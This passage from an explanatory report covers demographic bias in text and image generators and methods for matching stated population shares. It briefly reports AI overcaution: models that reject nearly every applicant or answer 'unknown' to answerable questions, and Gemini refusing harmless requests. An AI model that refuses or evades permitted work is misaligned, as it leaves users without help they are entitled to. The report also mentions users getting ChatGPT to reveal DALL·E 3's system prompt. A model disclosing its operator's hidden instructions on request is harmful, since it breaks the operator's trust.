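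A few extra remarks about populations are a small nuisance to someone generating patient cases. It is more serious if the model changes the patient, because a teacher who has specified the patient's details needs the model to keep them.

### Requests to ignore race or gender

Some instructions tell a model to ignore a person's group when it makes a decision. The 2023 admissions test on Anthropic's models showed that such an instruction can overcorrect. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reports a different failure in two much smaller models.

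They gave the models invented university applications in which only the applicant's name hinted at race. Their bias score compares the decisions for applicants with identical qualifications but Asian, Black, Latino or White names. It is 0 when all four groups get the same decision and 50 when two are always accepted and two always rejected. The table shows the results for Gemma 2B.

| Sentence added to the prompt | Bias score | Applicants admitted |
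|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% |
| Do not discriminate by race, gender or religion | 19.6 | 30% |
| The same, because it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | 42% |
| It is very important that these traits have no influence | 5.5 | 4% |
| The same, with "very" four times | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| We do not support affirmative action | 0 | 0% |

The two plain requests not to discriminate made the bias worse, and the other prompts reduced it only because the model rejected nearly everyone. With Llama 3.2 3B, five of the six prompts Nguyen and Tan tried had the opposite effect. The model accepted nearly every applicant, which also brought its bias score close to 0. If a score only compares groups, a model that gives everyone the same answer is rated perfectly fair, even when that answer is useless.

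Yang and colleagues found the same problem in question answering. They used the Bias Benchmark for QA, which mixes questions that the text answers with questions whose right answer is "unknown". A step-by-step prompt based on the 2023 Anthropic study raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 79% to 98%. But its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 89% to 71%, because it answered "unknown" to 27% of them. Another method, which adds a short phrase to the prompt, cut Mistral 7B's accuracy on the answerable questions from 77% to 17%.

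The benchmark's usual score for those questions hardly registers the damage:

$$s = 2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{all}}-n_{\text{unknown}}}-1$$

Here *n* counts the answers of each type, and 0 means no bias. The fraction excludes evasive answers, so Mistral's score improved from 4.7% to 3.1% while the model was failing most of the questions. When Yang and colleagues removed the "unknown" option, Mistral still did worse with the added phrase (66%) than without it (88%). Studies that report only the bias score may therefore make evasive models look fair.

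Other instructions hardly change the bias. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences that mention two workers and a pronoun, such as a doctor, a nurse and "her", and asked which worker the pronoun meant. They measured how much the choice of worker changed when the pronoun changed from male to female. For Llama 3 8B, the difference averaged 27.8 percentage points without an instruction, 25.8 with the best of their direct requests for unbiased answers, and 28.9 with placebo sentences such as "all people are alive".

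Stating the reverse of the stereotype, for example that most workers in a typically female job are men, had a much stronger effect. It cut the average difference to 9.3 points but reversed its direction in many occupations, and the correlation with the model's original biases went from 0.98 to −0.47. Saying "all" instead of "most" reversed the pattern more strongly, with a correlation of −0.62, and left a larger average difference of 18.1 points. The "all" version did not reverse Falcon 40B's biases, and no method that Sivakumar and colleagues tried worked consistently across models.

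Bias is even harder to reduce with instructions when a text only implies a person's group. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions that replaced labels such as "Muslim" with descriptions such as "prays namaz". In the open models, bias was more than six times as high with the descriptions as with the labels, and neither asking for unbiased answers nor step-by-step reasoning substantially closed the gap. An instruction to ignore religion may therefore have little effect when a text implies a person's religion without naming it.

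### When a general instruction is good enough

Instructions do better when judged only by whether they move the output in the right direction. In the OccuGender sentences, 58 of the 60 combinations of model and instruction came closer to equal thirds than the same model without an instruction, though sometimes only slightly. The two exceptions were the tuned Gemma 2 with the two most specific wordings. Kazemi and colleagues likewise found that instructions reduced the male skew in most models, even though they went too far.

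Such an instruction is also easy to add. The user writes one sentence and needs no access to the model's weights, no training data and no extra calls. In the medical test, where the equity sentence served no purpose, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

Some goals require no particular proportion. In the tuned versions of Mistral and Gemma 7B, instruction 4 raised the share of women in male-dominated jobs from 5% to 45%, which would serve a publisher who wants to avoid a book in which every engineer is a man. The same instruction would not help with nurses. Someone who first generates a small sample for each job without any instruction can see which jobs produce mostly men and add the instruction only to those prompts.

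## Image generators and instructions added by their makers

In many image generators, a language model rewrites the user's request before passing it to the image model. The company that runs the product can tell the language model to add a gender or an ethnicity, and users may not know about this instruction.

### From a request to a picture

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes this arrangement for DALL·E 3, an image model that OpenAI built into ChatGPT. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks and safety tests.) The process has four steps:

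1. The user types a short request, such as "a portrait of a veterinarian".
2. ChatGPT reads the request together with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the maker that users don't normally see.
3. ChatGPT writes a longer caption that fills in the scene. If the request leaves people undescribed, the caption may make the veterinarian a Black woman, for example.
4. The image model draws a picture from the caption.

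OpenAI had ChatGPT add these details because the people in early testers' images were mostly white, young and female. Early versions of the additions sometimes put people into scenes that had none, or gave human traits to nonhuman things. One person's ethnicity could also spread to another. In a test caption about two musicians, OpenAI described the guitarist's ethnicity but not the violinist's. When the caption described the guitarist as Asian, the violinist also looked Asian, though the word "African" had no such effect. A caption therefore has to describe each person to control who appears in a group scene.

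OpenAI also scored how well different setups rewrote requests. The scores are useful only for comparing the setups with each other. Tuning the system prompt raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second language model to revise the captions raised it to between 75 and 77. OpenAI released the 64.0 version because the extra step would have made the product slower and more complex.

Some newer image models don't depend on a separate caption writer. GPT-4o's image generation is part of the language model itself, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). But some still elaborate on the request. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a thinking mode that develops a basic prompt before producing the final picture.

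### Asking for diversity and naming a group

Image models usually start each picture from random noise and refine it to fit the text. The prompt "a portrait of a diverse doctor" gives them little to draw, since a single portrait cannot be diverse. "A portrait of a Black woman who is a doctor" describes features that one picture can show.

Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, ran an early test of general wording. They added sentences to requests for photos of people in various professions, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, judged each person's gender. Their score compares the number of men *m* with the number of women *w* in each profession *k*:

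$$D=\frac{\sum_k |m_k-w_k|}{\sum_k (m_k+w_k)}$$

A score of 0 means an even split in every profession, and 1 means each profession has only one gender. For a single profession, the score is twice the total variation distance (TV) from parity.

| Sentence added to the request | minDALL·E | DALL·E-mini | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| If all individuals can do the job irrespective of their gender | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
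| If all genders can do the job | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| If honesty is the best policy | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| If compassion is the basis of morality | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The "irrespective of their gender" sentence improved the balance in all three models, but none came close to an even split. The sentence about compassion, though unrelated to gender, improved DALL·E-mini's balance more than either gender sentence did. Some of an instruction's apparent effect may therefore come from any change to the prompt, regardless of its meaning. Small differences in the table are unreliable, because CLIP's gender labels matched those of human judges only 78–85% of the time.

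The gender sentence also caused new problems in Stable Diffusion. It reversed the imbalance for police officers by making most of them women, much as general instructions overshoot in text. The average number of pictures per profession that human judges considered good fell from 8.5 to 3. Some images showed several people, so the judges could not assign a single gender and left these images out of the score.

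One general phrase, "from diverse cultures", worked much better. It cut Stable Diffusion's imbalance between Western and non-Western people from 0.92 to 0.33 in pictures of weddings, brides and grooms. Bansal and colleagues found "culture" in a set of training captions alongside "Indian" 394 times, "Chinese" 322 times and "Western" only 75 times, so the phrase may have worked by pointing the model towards particular non-Western pictures. All three models are now several generations old.

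Image models are far more reliable when the prompt names a group. In *PreciseDebias* (2024), Clemmer, Ding and Feng trained a language model to add an ethnicity or gender to captions at set rates. They counted how often each group appeared in its captions, trained it further on the groups that fell short, and repeated this about ten times. Stable Diffusion then generated images from the captions, and the researchers judged the results by eye. The person matched the named ethnicity in 97.6% of 4,487 images and the named gender in more than 99% of 2,866. Hispanic people had the lowest match rate, at about 92%.

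The mix of people in the images depends on the captions and on how faithfully the image model draws them:

$$p_j=\sum_i q_i\,M_{ij}$$

Here *q* is the share of captions that name group *i*, *M* is the fraction of those captions that produce a person who looks like group *j*, and *p* is group *j*'s share of the images. If 2.4% of images show a different group from the one named, the TV between the mix in the captions and the mix in the images is at most 0.024.

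Writing captions that name each group at the right rate is harder. The census test in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* asked models for such captions, and most missed the stated shares by a wide margin. A product could have the same problem if it gives its caption-writing model percentages and calls it separately for each picture.

### Counting out the captions

Ordinary software can do the counting instead. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) presents a system in which the user first chooses a target, such as equal shares or the real make-up of a profession. GPT-4o lists the relevant groups and supplies statistics with sources and a confidence score. The software then multiplies each group's target share by the total number of images to set how many captions name that group. With 50 images and three equal groups, each group is named in about 17 captions, so the language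 model doesn't have to choose at random.

Nizam and Davis tested the system on 30 occupations and six other descriptions, such as "a smiling person". They used software to measure skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). By default, the two darkest types made up less than 2% of the people their main model, a version of Stable Diffusion, showed in high-status jobs, such as doctor, and more than 48% in low-status jobs. When the system requested equal numbers from each group, the share of the two darkest types in high-status jobs rose to 30%.

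The researchers also compared their system with three earlier methods. EntiGen builds on the benchmark by Bansal and colleagues, ITI-GEN learns from reference photos, and Fair Diffusion adjusts the image generation process inside the model. For the comparison, the researchers calculated the shares of light, medium and dark skin that each method produced, and summed the squared differences between those shares and equal thirds.

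| Method | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 | 0.378 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 | 0.335 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 | 0.086 |
| Counted captions | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.030 |

An error of 0.030, for example, corresponds to a split of roughly 46–33–21. Counted captions also reduced the average error in three other image models, from 0.147 to 0.013 in SDXL Turbo, from 0.039 to 0.012 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 0.029 to 0.007 in DALL·E 2.

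EntiGen and ITI-GEN made matters worse because they overshot. With EntiGen, 93% of people in low-status jobs had dark skin. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions in the training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so the words "dark skin" change a picture a lot and "light skin" hardly changes it. They did not test this explanation separately. As it would predict, their own system was least accurate for low-status jobs in the main model, where it had to lighten the default skin tone.

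The results for occupations are weaker evidence because the captions named racial and ethnic groups in equal numbers, while the error measures how far skin tones were from equal thirds. A set of pictures could meet one of these targets and miss the other. The six other descriptions are a better test because their captions specified skin tone directly. For "a person suspected of a crime" and "a person with a criminal record", where the default leaned towards dark skin, all six skin types ended up within 2 percentage points of an equal share. Nizam and Davis did not check whether naming a group also changed people's clothes, expressions or surroundings.

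### How much one word can change

Researchers can't tell whether an instruction works without knowing what the image model produces when the instruction is absent, and small changes in a prompt's wording can change that default completely. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in January 2026. Each model generated 400 pictures for each of four descriptions that most people would consider interchangeable, and software classified each person's apparent gender as male or female.

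| Description | Women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 87% | 1% |
| "an individual" | 90% | 8% |
| "a person" | 99% | 36% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 73% |
| All four | 94% | 29% |

The two models had opposite gender defaults, which would be hidden by the combined figure of 62% women. In GPT Image 1.5, replacing "a human being" with "someone" changed the results from almost all men to a clear majority of women. Neither description mentions gender, so a user who changed the wording while adding an instruction could easily credit the instruction with the change. The models agreed much more on race, and the software classified about 96% of all the people as white.

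Adjectives can have a similar effect. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues generated 15,000 portraits of hospital staff with six open models, adding words such as "corporate" or "beautiful" before "portrait". In FLUX.1-dev, men made up 67% of surgeons in "corporate" portraits but only 5% in "beautiful" ones. Qwen-Image produced only male surgeons, whichever word was used. None of the 3,000 portraits of nurses from the six models showed a man, so changing the adjective made no difference there.

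A fair test of an instruction would keep the rest of the request fixed and include a placebo. Outsiders can do this with open models they run themselves. Vandewiele and colleagues left out products such as DALL·E 3 because users can't see the instructions added to their requests, and the makers can change those instructions without notice.

### The rules behind DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

For the same reason, released products provide weaker evidence than experiments. One bad picture can show that a product's rules sometimes fail, but not how often or which part of the system is responsible. Users also tend to share the most striking failures, so their examples are not a random sample.

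In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to DALL·E 2 that applied when a request described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the change was meant to reflect the diversity of the world's population. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. This figure is hard to interpret without the underlying percentages, since it could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also measures whether users noticed some variety, which is much easier to achieve than matching the world's population.

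OpenAI did not explain how the change worked. NBC News' *No quick fix* reported that users suspected the product was secretly adding words such as "female" or "Black" to their requests. OpenAI had also intervened earlier, during training, because filtering explicit pictures out of the training data had sometimes led models to draw more men. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes the correction. DALL·E 2's gender mix thus reflected at least two interventions, and users could not separate their effects.

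More is known about DALL·E 3, because users got ChatGPT to repeat its system prompt. The Decoder published an early version in *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*. OpenAI had not confirmed the text, but different accounts received the same wording, and the DALL·E 3 system card describes the same general approach. The prompt required ChatGPT to write four captions by default, which amounts to a short list request. ChatGPT also had to state each person's descent and gender directly, "not abstractly reference them", and could use the word "diverse" only for groups of more than three people.

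In December 2023, Derek Leben obtained a later version of the prompt, which he and Vincent Conitzer quote in an essay on the ethics of such rules. This version banned the words "various" and "diverse" altogether and added a target: "Use all possible different DESCENTS with EQUAL probability." This instruction about descent is explicit, but the one about gender is implicit because it said only that people in one occupation should not all be the same gender.

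Even the explicit part was unclear. The prompt listed six example descents, including both "Caucasian" and "White". Choosing evenly among the six would make a third of people white and would leave out East Asian people. The prompt also asked for choices "grounded in reality", which in most professions conflicts with giving every group equal odds.

Conitzer and Leben question the target of equal odds for each racial group. With five groups, one that makes up 1% of the population could appear in a fifth of the pictures. They prefer targets based on population or workforce figures, though they accept that someone could defend a larger correction to make up for past unfairness. They also see an advantage in plain-language rules, because outsiders can read them and point out faults.

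Conitzer found that OpenAI had removed the rule by January 2024. Conitzer and Leben describe obvious effects on the pictures but illustrate them with one image of basketball players and one of scientists. Without counts from before and after, the removal cannot show how close ChatGPT came to equal odds while the rule was in force.

### When a request already implies who should appear

A diversity instruction that suits the prompt "a doctor" can give absurd results for a historical scene. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) reports that in February 2024, Google's Gemini app drew racially diverse groups when users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and added non-white people to pictures of the US Founding Fathers. Google stopped the app from making pictures of people about three weeks after launching the image generator.

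Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests that clearly should not produce a range. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

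Raghavan does not say in his account whether the tuning changed the system prompt, the model's training or both. The episode is therefore good evidence that a general rule can have unintended results, but weak evidence about adding words to prompts.

Before a product applies any target, it has to work out whether the request leaves the person's identity open:

| Request | What it already implies | Suitable response |
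|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | Nothing about race or gender | A range of people |
| "a white veterinarian with a dog" | The person's race | A white veterinarian |
| "the Founding Fathers" | The race and gender of real people | No variation in either |
| "a construction worker stands next to a white truck" | Only the colour of the truck | A range of people |

Simple software rules handle these distinctions poorly. Clemmer and colleagues tried a rule that searched for ethnic terms. It treated "white" in the truck request as the worker's race and left the request unchanged, and every worker in the resulting pictures was white. Another rule, which searched for people's names, changed "Jim from accounting" to "Hispanic Jim from accounting". Language models are better at using context, but Gemini's failures show that they can still get obvious cases wrong.

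Stating exact percentages does not solve this problem. An instruction to use every descent with equal probability would be just as wrong for a picture of the Founding Fathers as a vague request for diversity. A model that followed it perfectly would produce more errors than one that often ignored it. The maker has to say when the target applies. DALL·E 3's early system prompt included instructions for ChatGPT not to alter memes or the origins of fictional characters, but it had no general exception for history.

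Some requests, such as "a scientist in the 1950s", fall between the clear cases. This one allows for women and people who are not white, but probably at lower rates than today. For such requests, the right target depends on the period and country as well as the job.

### What OpenAI measures

The 2025 addendum on GPT-4o includes a test for this kind of error. OpenAI prompted the models for people whose attributes should not vary, such as "The founding fathers", and checked whether the pictures showed those attributes. GPT-4o was right 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3.

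A model could pass that test by drawing the most typical person every time, so the results are only useful alongside a measure of variety. OpenAI also requested pictures of individuals ("a doctor") and groups ("three construction workers") without specifying gender or race. The last two rows of the table show how many requests for individuals produced more than one gender or race across 20 attempts.

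| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Women, pictures of individuals | 14% | 21% |
| Women, pictures of groups | 35% | 44% |
| White people, pictures of individuals | 90% | 67% |
| White people, pictures of groups | 81% | 64% |
| Requests with more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Requests with more than one race | 52% | 85% |

GPT-4o produced more variety than DALL·E 3 and was also more accurate on requests with a fixed answer, so this comparison showed no trade-off between variety and accuracy. But for 54% of the requests for individuals, all 20 people GPT-4o generated were still the same gender.

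The measure in the last two rows is also lenient. It counts a request as varied if even one of the 20 pictures differs from the rest. If an image model makes 5% of engineers women, the chance that at least one appears in 20 pictures is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

A model with a 95–5 split would therefore pass about two times in three.

OpenAI does not specify a correct mix of people, and it notes that its defaults may not match any particular country. Its figures can therefore show that one model's pictures are more varied than another's, but not how far either is from a target. OpenAI hopes eventually to adapt the defaults to each user's location.

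In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI planned to use these measures of variety to track its progress on gender. Neither its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) contains figures on demographic representation. Both concentrate on harmful content, such as sexual or violent pictures, and on biological risks. OpenAI may still measure representation internally, but the cards don't show whether its newer image models draw a more balanced range of people.

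## Methods that come closer to a stated distribution

Most explicit instructions fail because the model has to make a random choice. Some alternatives take that choice away from the model, and others help it choose more accurately. The simplest alternative is to let ordinary software decide who appears.

### Drawing the group in code

A program can pick each person's gender and race before it calls the model, then name them in the request: "Write a short biography of an engineer who is a Hispanic woman." The model then only has to follow a fixed instruction, which models do well, instead of choosing at random. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to give the same answer every time, it did so in all 200 calls.

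The program works as follows:

1. Write down the target share of every combination of gender and race.
2. Multiply each share by the number of profiles and round down. Give the leftover places to the combinations with the largest fractions.
3. Make a list with one entry per profile and shuffle it.
4. For each entry, make a separate call that names the gender and race.
5. Check that each profile matches its entry, and repeat any call that went wrong.

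Suppose a user wants 100 profiles that match the US census figures used in the coat experiment: 50.5% women, and 57.5% White, 20.0% Hispanic, 12.6% Black, 6.5% Asian and 3.4% other. If women and men should have the same racial mix, the share for each combination of gender and race is the gender's share multiplied by the race's share. For Black women, this is 0.505 × 0.126 = 0.0636, or 6.36 profiles in 100.

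| Race | Women, exact | Women, final | Men, exact | Men, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 29.04 | 29 | 28.46 | 29 |
| Hispanic | 10.10 | 10 | 9.90 | 10 |
| Black | 6.36 | 6 | 6.24 | 6 |
| Asian | 3.28 | 3 | 3.22 | 3 |
| Other | 1.72 | 2 | 1.68 | 2 |
| Total | 50.5 | 50 | 49.5 | 50 |

Rounding down fills 96 of the 100 places. The other four go to a Hispanic man, a White man, and a woman and a man in the "other" category. Across the ten combinations of gender and race, the total variation distance (TV) from the target is 0.012.

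Multiplying the gender and race shares is wrong if the share of women differs between racial groups, as it may in a workforce, and the user then needs a figure for each combination. Setting gender and race separately can also hide a serious error. If the target is 25% each of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, a set of 50 White women and 50 Black men has the right totals for gender and race but no Black women or White men. Its total variation distance (TV) from the target across the four combinations is 0.5.

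The program could instead draw each profile's group at random, using the target shares as probabilities. With 100 profiles, the average TV across the ten combinations would be about 0.10, and there would be an 18% chance of no women in the "other" category. Assigning each group a fixed number of places is therefore better when the size of the set is known. Random draws suit a product that writes cases one at a time with no fixed total, though a shuffled list that starts again when it runs out gives steadier results.

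Survey simulations already use software to choose personas. In one experiment, Jang and colleagues used software to pick 100 real respondents for each Pew survey question, weighted to represent the US population, and turn each respondent into a one-sentence persona for GPT-4o. Copying a whole respondent preserves the links between attributes, such as age and income, that drawing each one separately would lose.

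The same experiment shows that code controls only the attributes it draws. The personas had realistic demographics, but their pooled answers were still far from the survey results. Similarly, a set of engineers with the right genders and races could nearly all have the same age, home town and career. The user can draw those attributes in code too, given figures for them. Descriptions can still be stereotyped when the counts are balanced, so they need a separate check.

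A model can also call a random number generator. Misaki and Akiba gave DeepSeek-R1 two such tools and asked it each open-ended question eight times. The model often got a tool's name or inputs wrong. With the tools, it averaged 5.7 different answers out of eight, compared with 4.7 when simply asked for variety. The test used the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, and newer models may handle tools better. A program that draws the group before calling the model avoids these tool errors.

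### Quotas in a list

Someone who cannot write code can put the counts into a list request, such as "Write 20 short profiles of engineers, ten women and ten men." GPT-4o's lists came close to the stated distribution in the ten-variant prompt trial, with an average TV of only 0.03.

Small groups are harder to fit into a list. An Asian share of 6.5% comes to 1.3 people in a list of 20. If the user rounds this to one in every list, the overall share will be 5%, however many lists they request. The user can fix this by working out the count for the whole set and varying the quota between lists. Ten lists of 20 should contain 13 Asian people, so the user can request one Asian person in each of seven lists and two in each of the other three.

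Models also sometimes stop long lists early, which can leave the lists unbalanced as well as short. If a model lists ten women first and stops after 15 people, the list has only five men. Asking for a mixed order reduces the imbalance, but the user still has to count the entries.

If full-length stories or patient cases don't fit in one answer, the user can first request a list of names, ages and groups, then make a separate call for each person. The people in such a list are not independent of one another, because the model may make each one different from the last.

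### Asking for the probabilities

A model can also write out the distribution and have software draw from it. In the ten-variant trial, this also gave an average total variation distance (TV) of 0.03, about what chance alone produces in 200 draws.

Asking the model for the target shares helps when the user knows the kind of target but not the numbers. *A Note on Statistically Accurate Tabular Data Generation Using Large Language Models* does this for ethnicity by age in California. A user who already has the shares doesn't need this step, because the software can draw from those figures directly. Unlike an implicit instruction, this step makes the model's figures visible, so the user can check them against official statistics and correct them before generating any people.

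The distributions a model writes out are often more accurate than its separate answers, but they still contain errors. Jang and colleagues tested three small open models on 24 survey questions with two to four options. The average total variation distance (TV) from the real results was 0.18 to 0.20 for the distributions the models wrote out, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the pooled answers of 100 personas. For a population with no reliable data, nobody can check the model's figures in advance.

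In verbalized sampling, a similar method, the model lists several possible answers with a probability for each, and software draws one of them. On the 100 survey questions that Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, verbalized sampling had an average total variation distance (TV) of 0.23, compared with 0.22 for a plain request for the distribution, a difference that could be due to chance.

Small models struggle even with the format. When Arabi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for five outcomes with probabilities, their software could read no more than 45% of the replies with any prompt. Even with ten replies pooled per target, the method removed only 12% of the error. They note that the method's inventors tested much larger models and found that the benefit grew with model size.

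### Computing the choice from a random string

In String Seed of Thought, Misaki and Akiba change only the prompt. They instruct the model to write a complex random string, compute its choice from that string, and then answer.

In one test, the target was 30% heads and 70% tails. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the string `8sD$kF3!pL9@zG2#rH4%tJ6&uK0*oM1` and converted it to a number from 0 to 99, with anything below 30 meaning heads. It started from zero and, for each character in turn, multiplied the running total by 256, added the character's ASCII code and kept only the last two digits.

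| Character | Code | Calculation | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 0 × 256 + 56 = 56 | 56 |
| s | 115 | 56 × 256 + 115 = 14,451 | 51 |
| D | 68 | 51 × 256 + 68 = 13,124 | 24 |
| *27 more characters* | | | |
| 1 | 49 | 5 × 256 + 49 = 1,329 | 29 |

The result was 29, so the model answered heads. In a request for 30% women and 70% men, the same number would select a woman.

A similar procedure failed in the ten-variant trial, where GPT-4o had to state a random number directly and its numbers fell in too narrow a range. A string spreads the randomness over many characters, and the arithmetic combines them. For a fair coin, DeepSeek-R1 usually added up the character codes and checked whether the total was odd or even. If each code is odd with probability *p*, independently of the others, the total of *n* codes is odd with probability

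$$P(\text{odd}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1-(1-2p)^n\big]$$

Suppose the model favours odd codes, so that *p* is 0.7. One character gives an odd total 70% of the time, two characters 42%, and ten characters 49.995%. A long string can therefore give close to a 50/50 split even when every character is biased. The characters in real strings are not fully independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove that a suitable formula still works if each character remains somewhat unpredictable.

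The table compares the average TV with and without the random string on the 30–70 target and the nine-option target, where one option should get 36%.

| Model | 30–70, plain | 30–70, string | Nine options, plain | Nine options, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
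| o4-mini-high | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

An ordinary random number generator scored 0.04 and 0.13, so DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B came about as close to the target as random sampling allows. Misaki and Akiba mostly report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which makes the gains look larger than total variation distance (TV) does. For GPT-4o on the 30–70 target, the divergence fell by 92% and the TV by 64%.

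On the fair coin, QwQ-32B's plain answers were already accurate, and it did slightly worse when it generated a string first. Misaki and Akiba examined 1,000 of its replies and found that 947 of the strings began with the digit 7. In 50 replies, the model chose using only the first character, although the prompt tells it to use the whole string. Of those 50, 43 gave tails because the string began with 7.

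String length also matters. On the nine-option target, DeepSeek-R1's TV was 0.45 with eight characters, 0.14 with about 25, and 0.26 with about 140. Misaki and Akiba suggest that long strings lead to more arithmetic mistakes. They also advise making the model write out the calculation, because otherwise it may give a made-up result without using the string.

None of these tests involved inventing people. For a biography, the prompt would have to make the model compute the person's gender and race before it starts writing, so that a name or pronoun doesn't determine them first. The reader also sees the string and the calculation unless the software removes them.

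Misaki and Akiba also tried giving DeepSeek-R1 a new computer-generated random string in every call. This helped, but on uneven targets it was less accurate than having the model generate its own string. A program that can insert a random string can also choose the group at random, so having the model generate the string is most useful to people who can change only the prompt.

### Varying the wording across calls

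A collapsed model gives the same answer to the same prompt, but it may give a different one when the wording changes. Jang and colleagues used this to spread out the answers of their survey personas. For each call, software picked one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three ways of presenting the persona, giving 36 combinations. GPT-4o's average TV distance from the survey results fell 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36, with no extra calls.

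Most of the improvement came from changes that affect how the question reads. In a smaller trial on 13 questions, changing only the order of the options gave 60% of the full improvement, and changing only the phrasing gave 56%. Changing spaces, punctuation and the opening words gave 13%.

With the new wordings, the gaps between Democratic and Republican personas moved closer to the gaps in the real survey, and the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68. The added variety was therefore not just noise, because scattering everyone's answers should have shrunk those gaps.

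But the survey test did not state a target, and rewording a prompt cannot steer the results toward one. If a model writes about a woman in response to 60% of the wordings and a man in response to the rest, the set will be about 60% women, whatever percentage the prompt asks for. Misaki and Akiba's results fit this. They gave DeepSeek-R1 50 paraphrases of a request and shuffled the options each time. Among the alternatives to their own method, this worked best when all options should have been equally likely, but it did worse on uneven targets.

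Results are also discouraging for questions with two options, the usual case for gender. On eight such survey questions, Jang and colleagues' rewording lowered the average TV of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.18 to 0.16, raised that of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.15 to 0.22, and barely changed that of Qwen3-8B. Eight questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results give no reason to expect rewording to produce an even gender split.

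Rewording the prompt may be more useful for details that have no target distribution. When asked for occupations, Qwen3-8B gave answers about as varied as six equally common occupations with a fixed prompt, and about 24 with ten paraphrases. A user could have code choose each person's gender and race, and vary the prompt's wording to avoid getting the same life story every time.

### Training the model to match stated shares

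Changing the model itself is the most demanding option. Standard reinforcement learning scores each answer by itself, so it cannot reward a model for giving the right mix. Arabi and colleagues score each answer by how often the same answer appears among the other answers to the prompt. The score for answer *i* is

$$A_i = 2\,\big(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

Here *q* is the target share of the model's answer, and *p̂* is that answer's share among the other answers in the group. The score is positive if the answer is too rare and negative if it is too common.

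Suppose the target is 70% women and 30% men, and the model writes about nine women and one man. For each woman, eight of the other nine people are women, so the score is 2 × (0.70 − 0.89) = −0.38. For the man, none of the other nine is a man, so the score is 2 × (0.30 − 0) = 0.60. The training method subtracts the group's average, which is −0.28. This leaves −0.10 for each woman and +0.88 for the man, so training makes men more likely in the next round. At seven women and three men, the adjusted scores shrink to −0.03 and +0.06.

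If all the answers in a group shared a single score, subtracting the group's average would leave zero for each answer, and the model would learn nothing.

The per-answer score has the same problem if a model has collapsed completely. Ten women would each score −0.60, and subtracting the average would leave zero. Arabi and colleagues used groups of 64 answers, but with a model as collapsed as GPT-4o, the answers within almost every group would be identical. Such a model would first need another way to produce the rarer answer. The model in their study, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had not collapsed as far.

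They trained one version on 80 standard distributions, such as biased coins, and another on survey opinions and draws of coloured balls from an urn. The table gives the typical excess error, which is the TV minus the TV a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard distributions used in training* | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Same types of distribution, new settings* | 0.48 | 0.16 |
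| Five new types of distribution | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| New urn questions | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| New survey questions | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Book preferences by demographic group, not used in training | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| New urn and survey questions without stated shares | 0.31 | 0.11 |

\* Excluding one type of distribution with many very rare outcomes.

The last row is the most relevant to implicit instructions. In that test, the model had to infer the shares from context, such as the respondent's country, and it improved even though all its training prompts had stated the shares.

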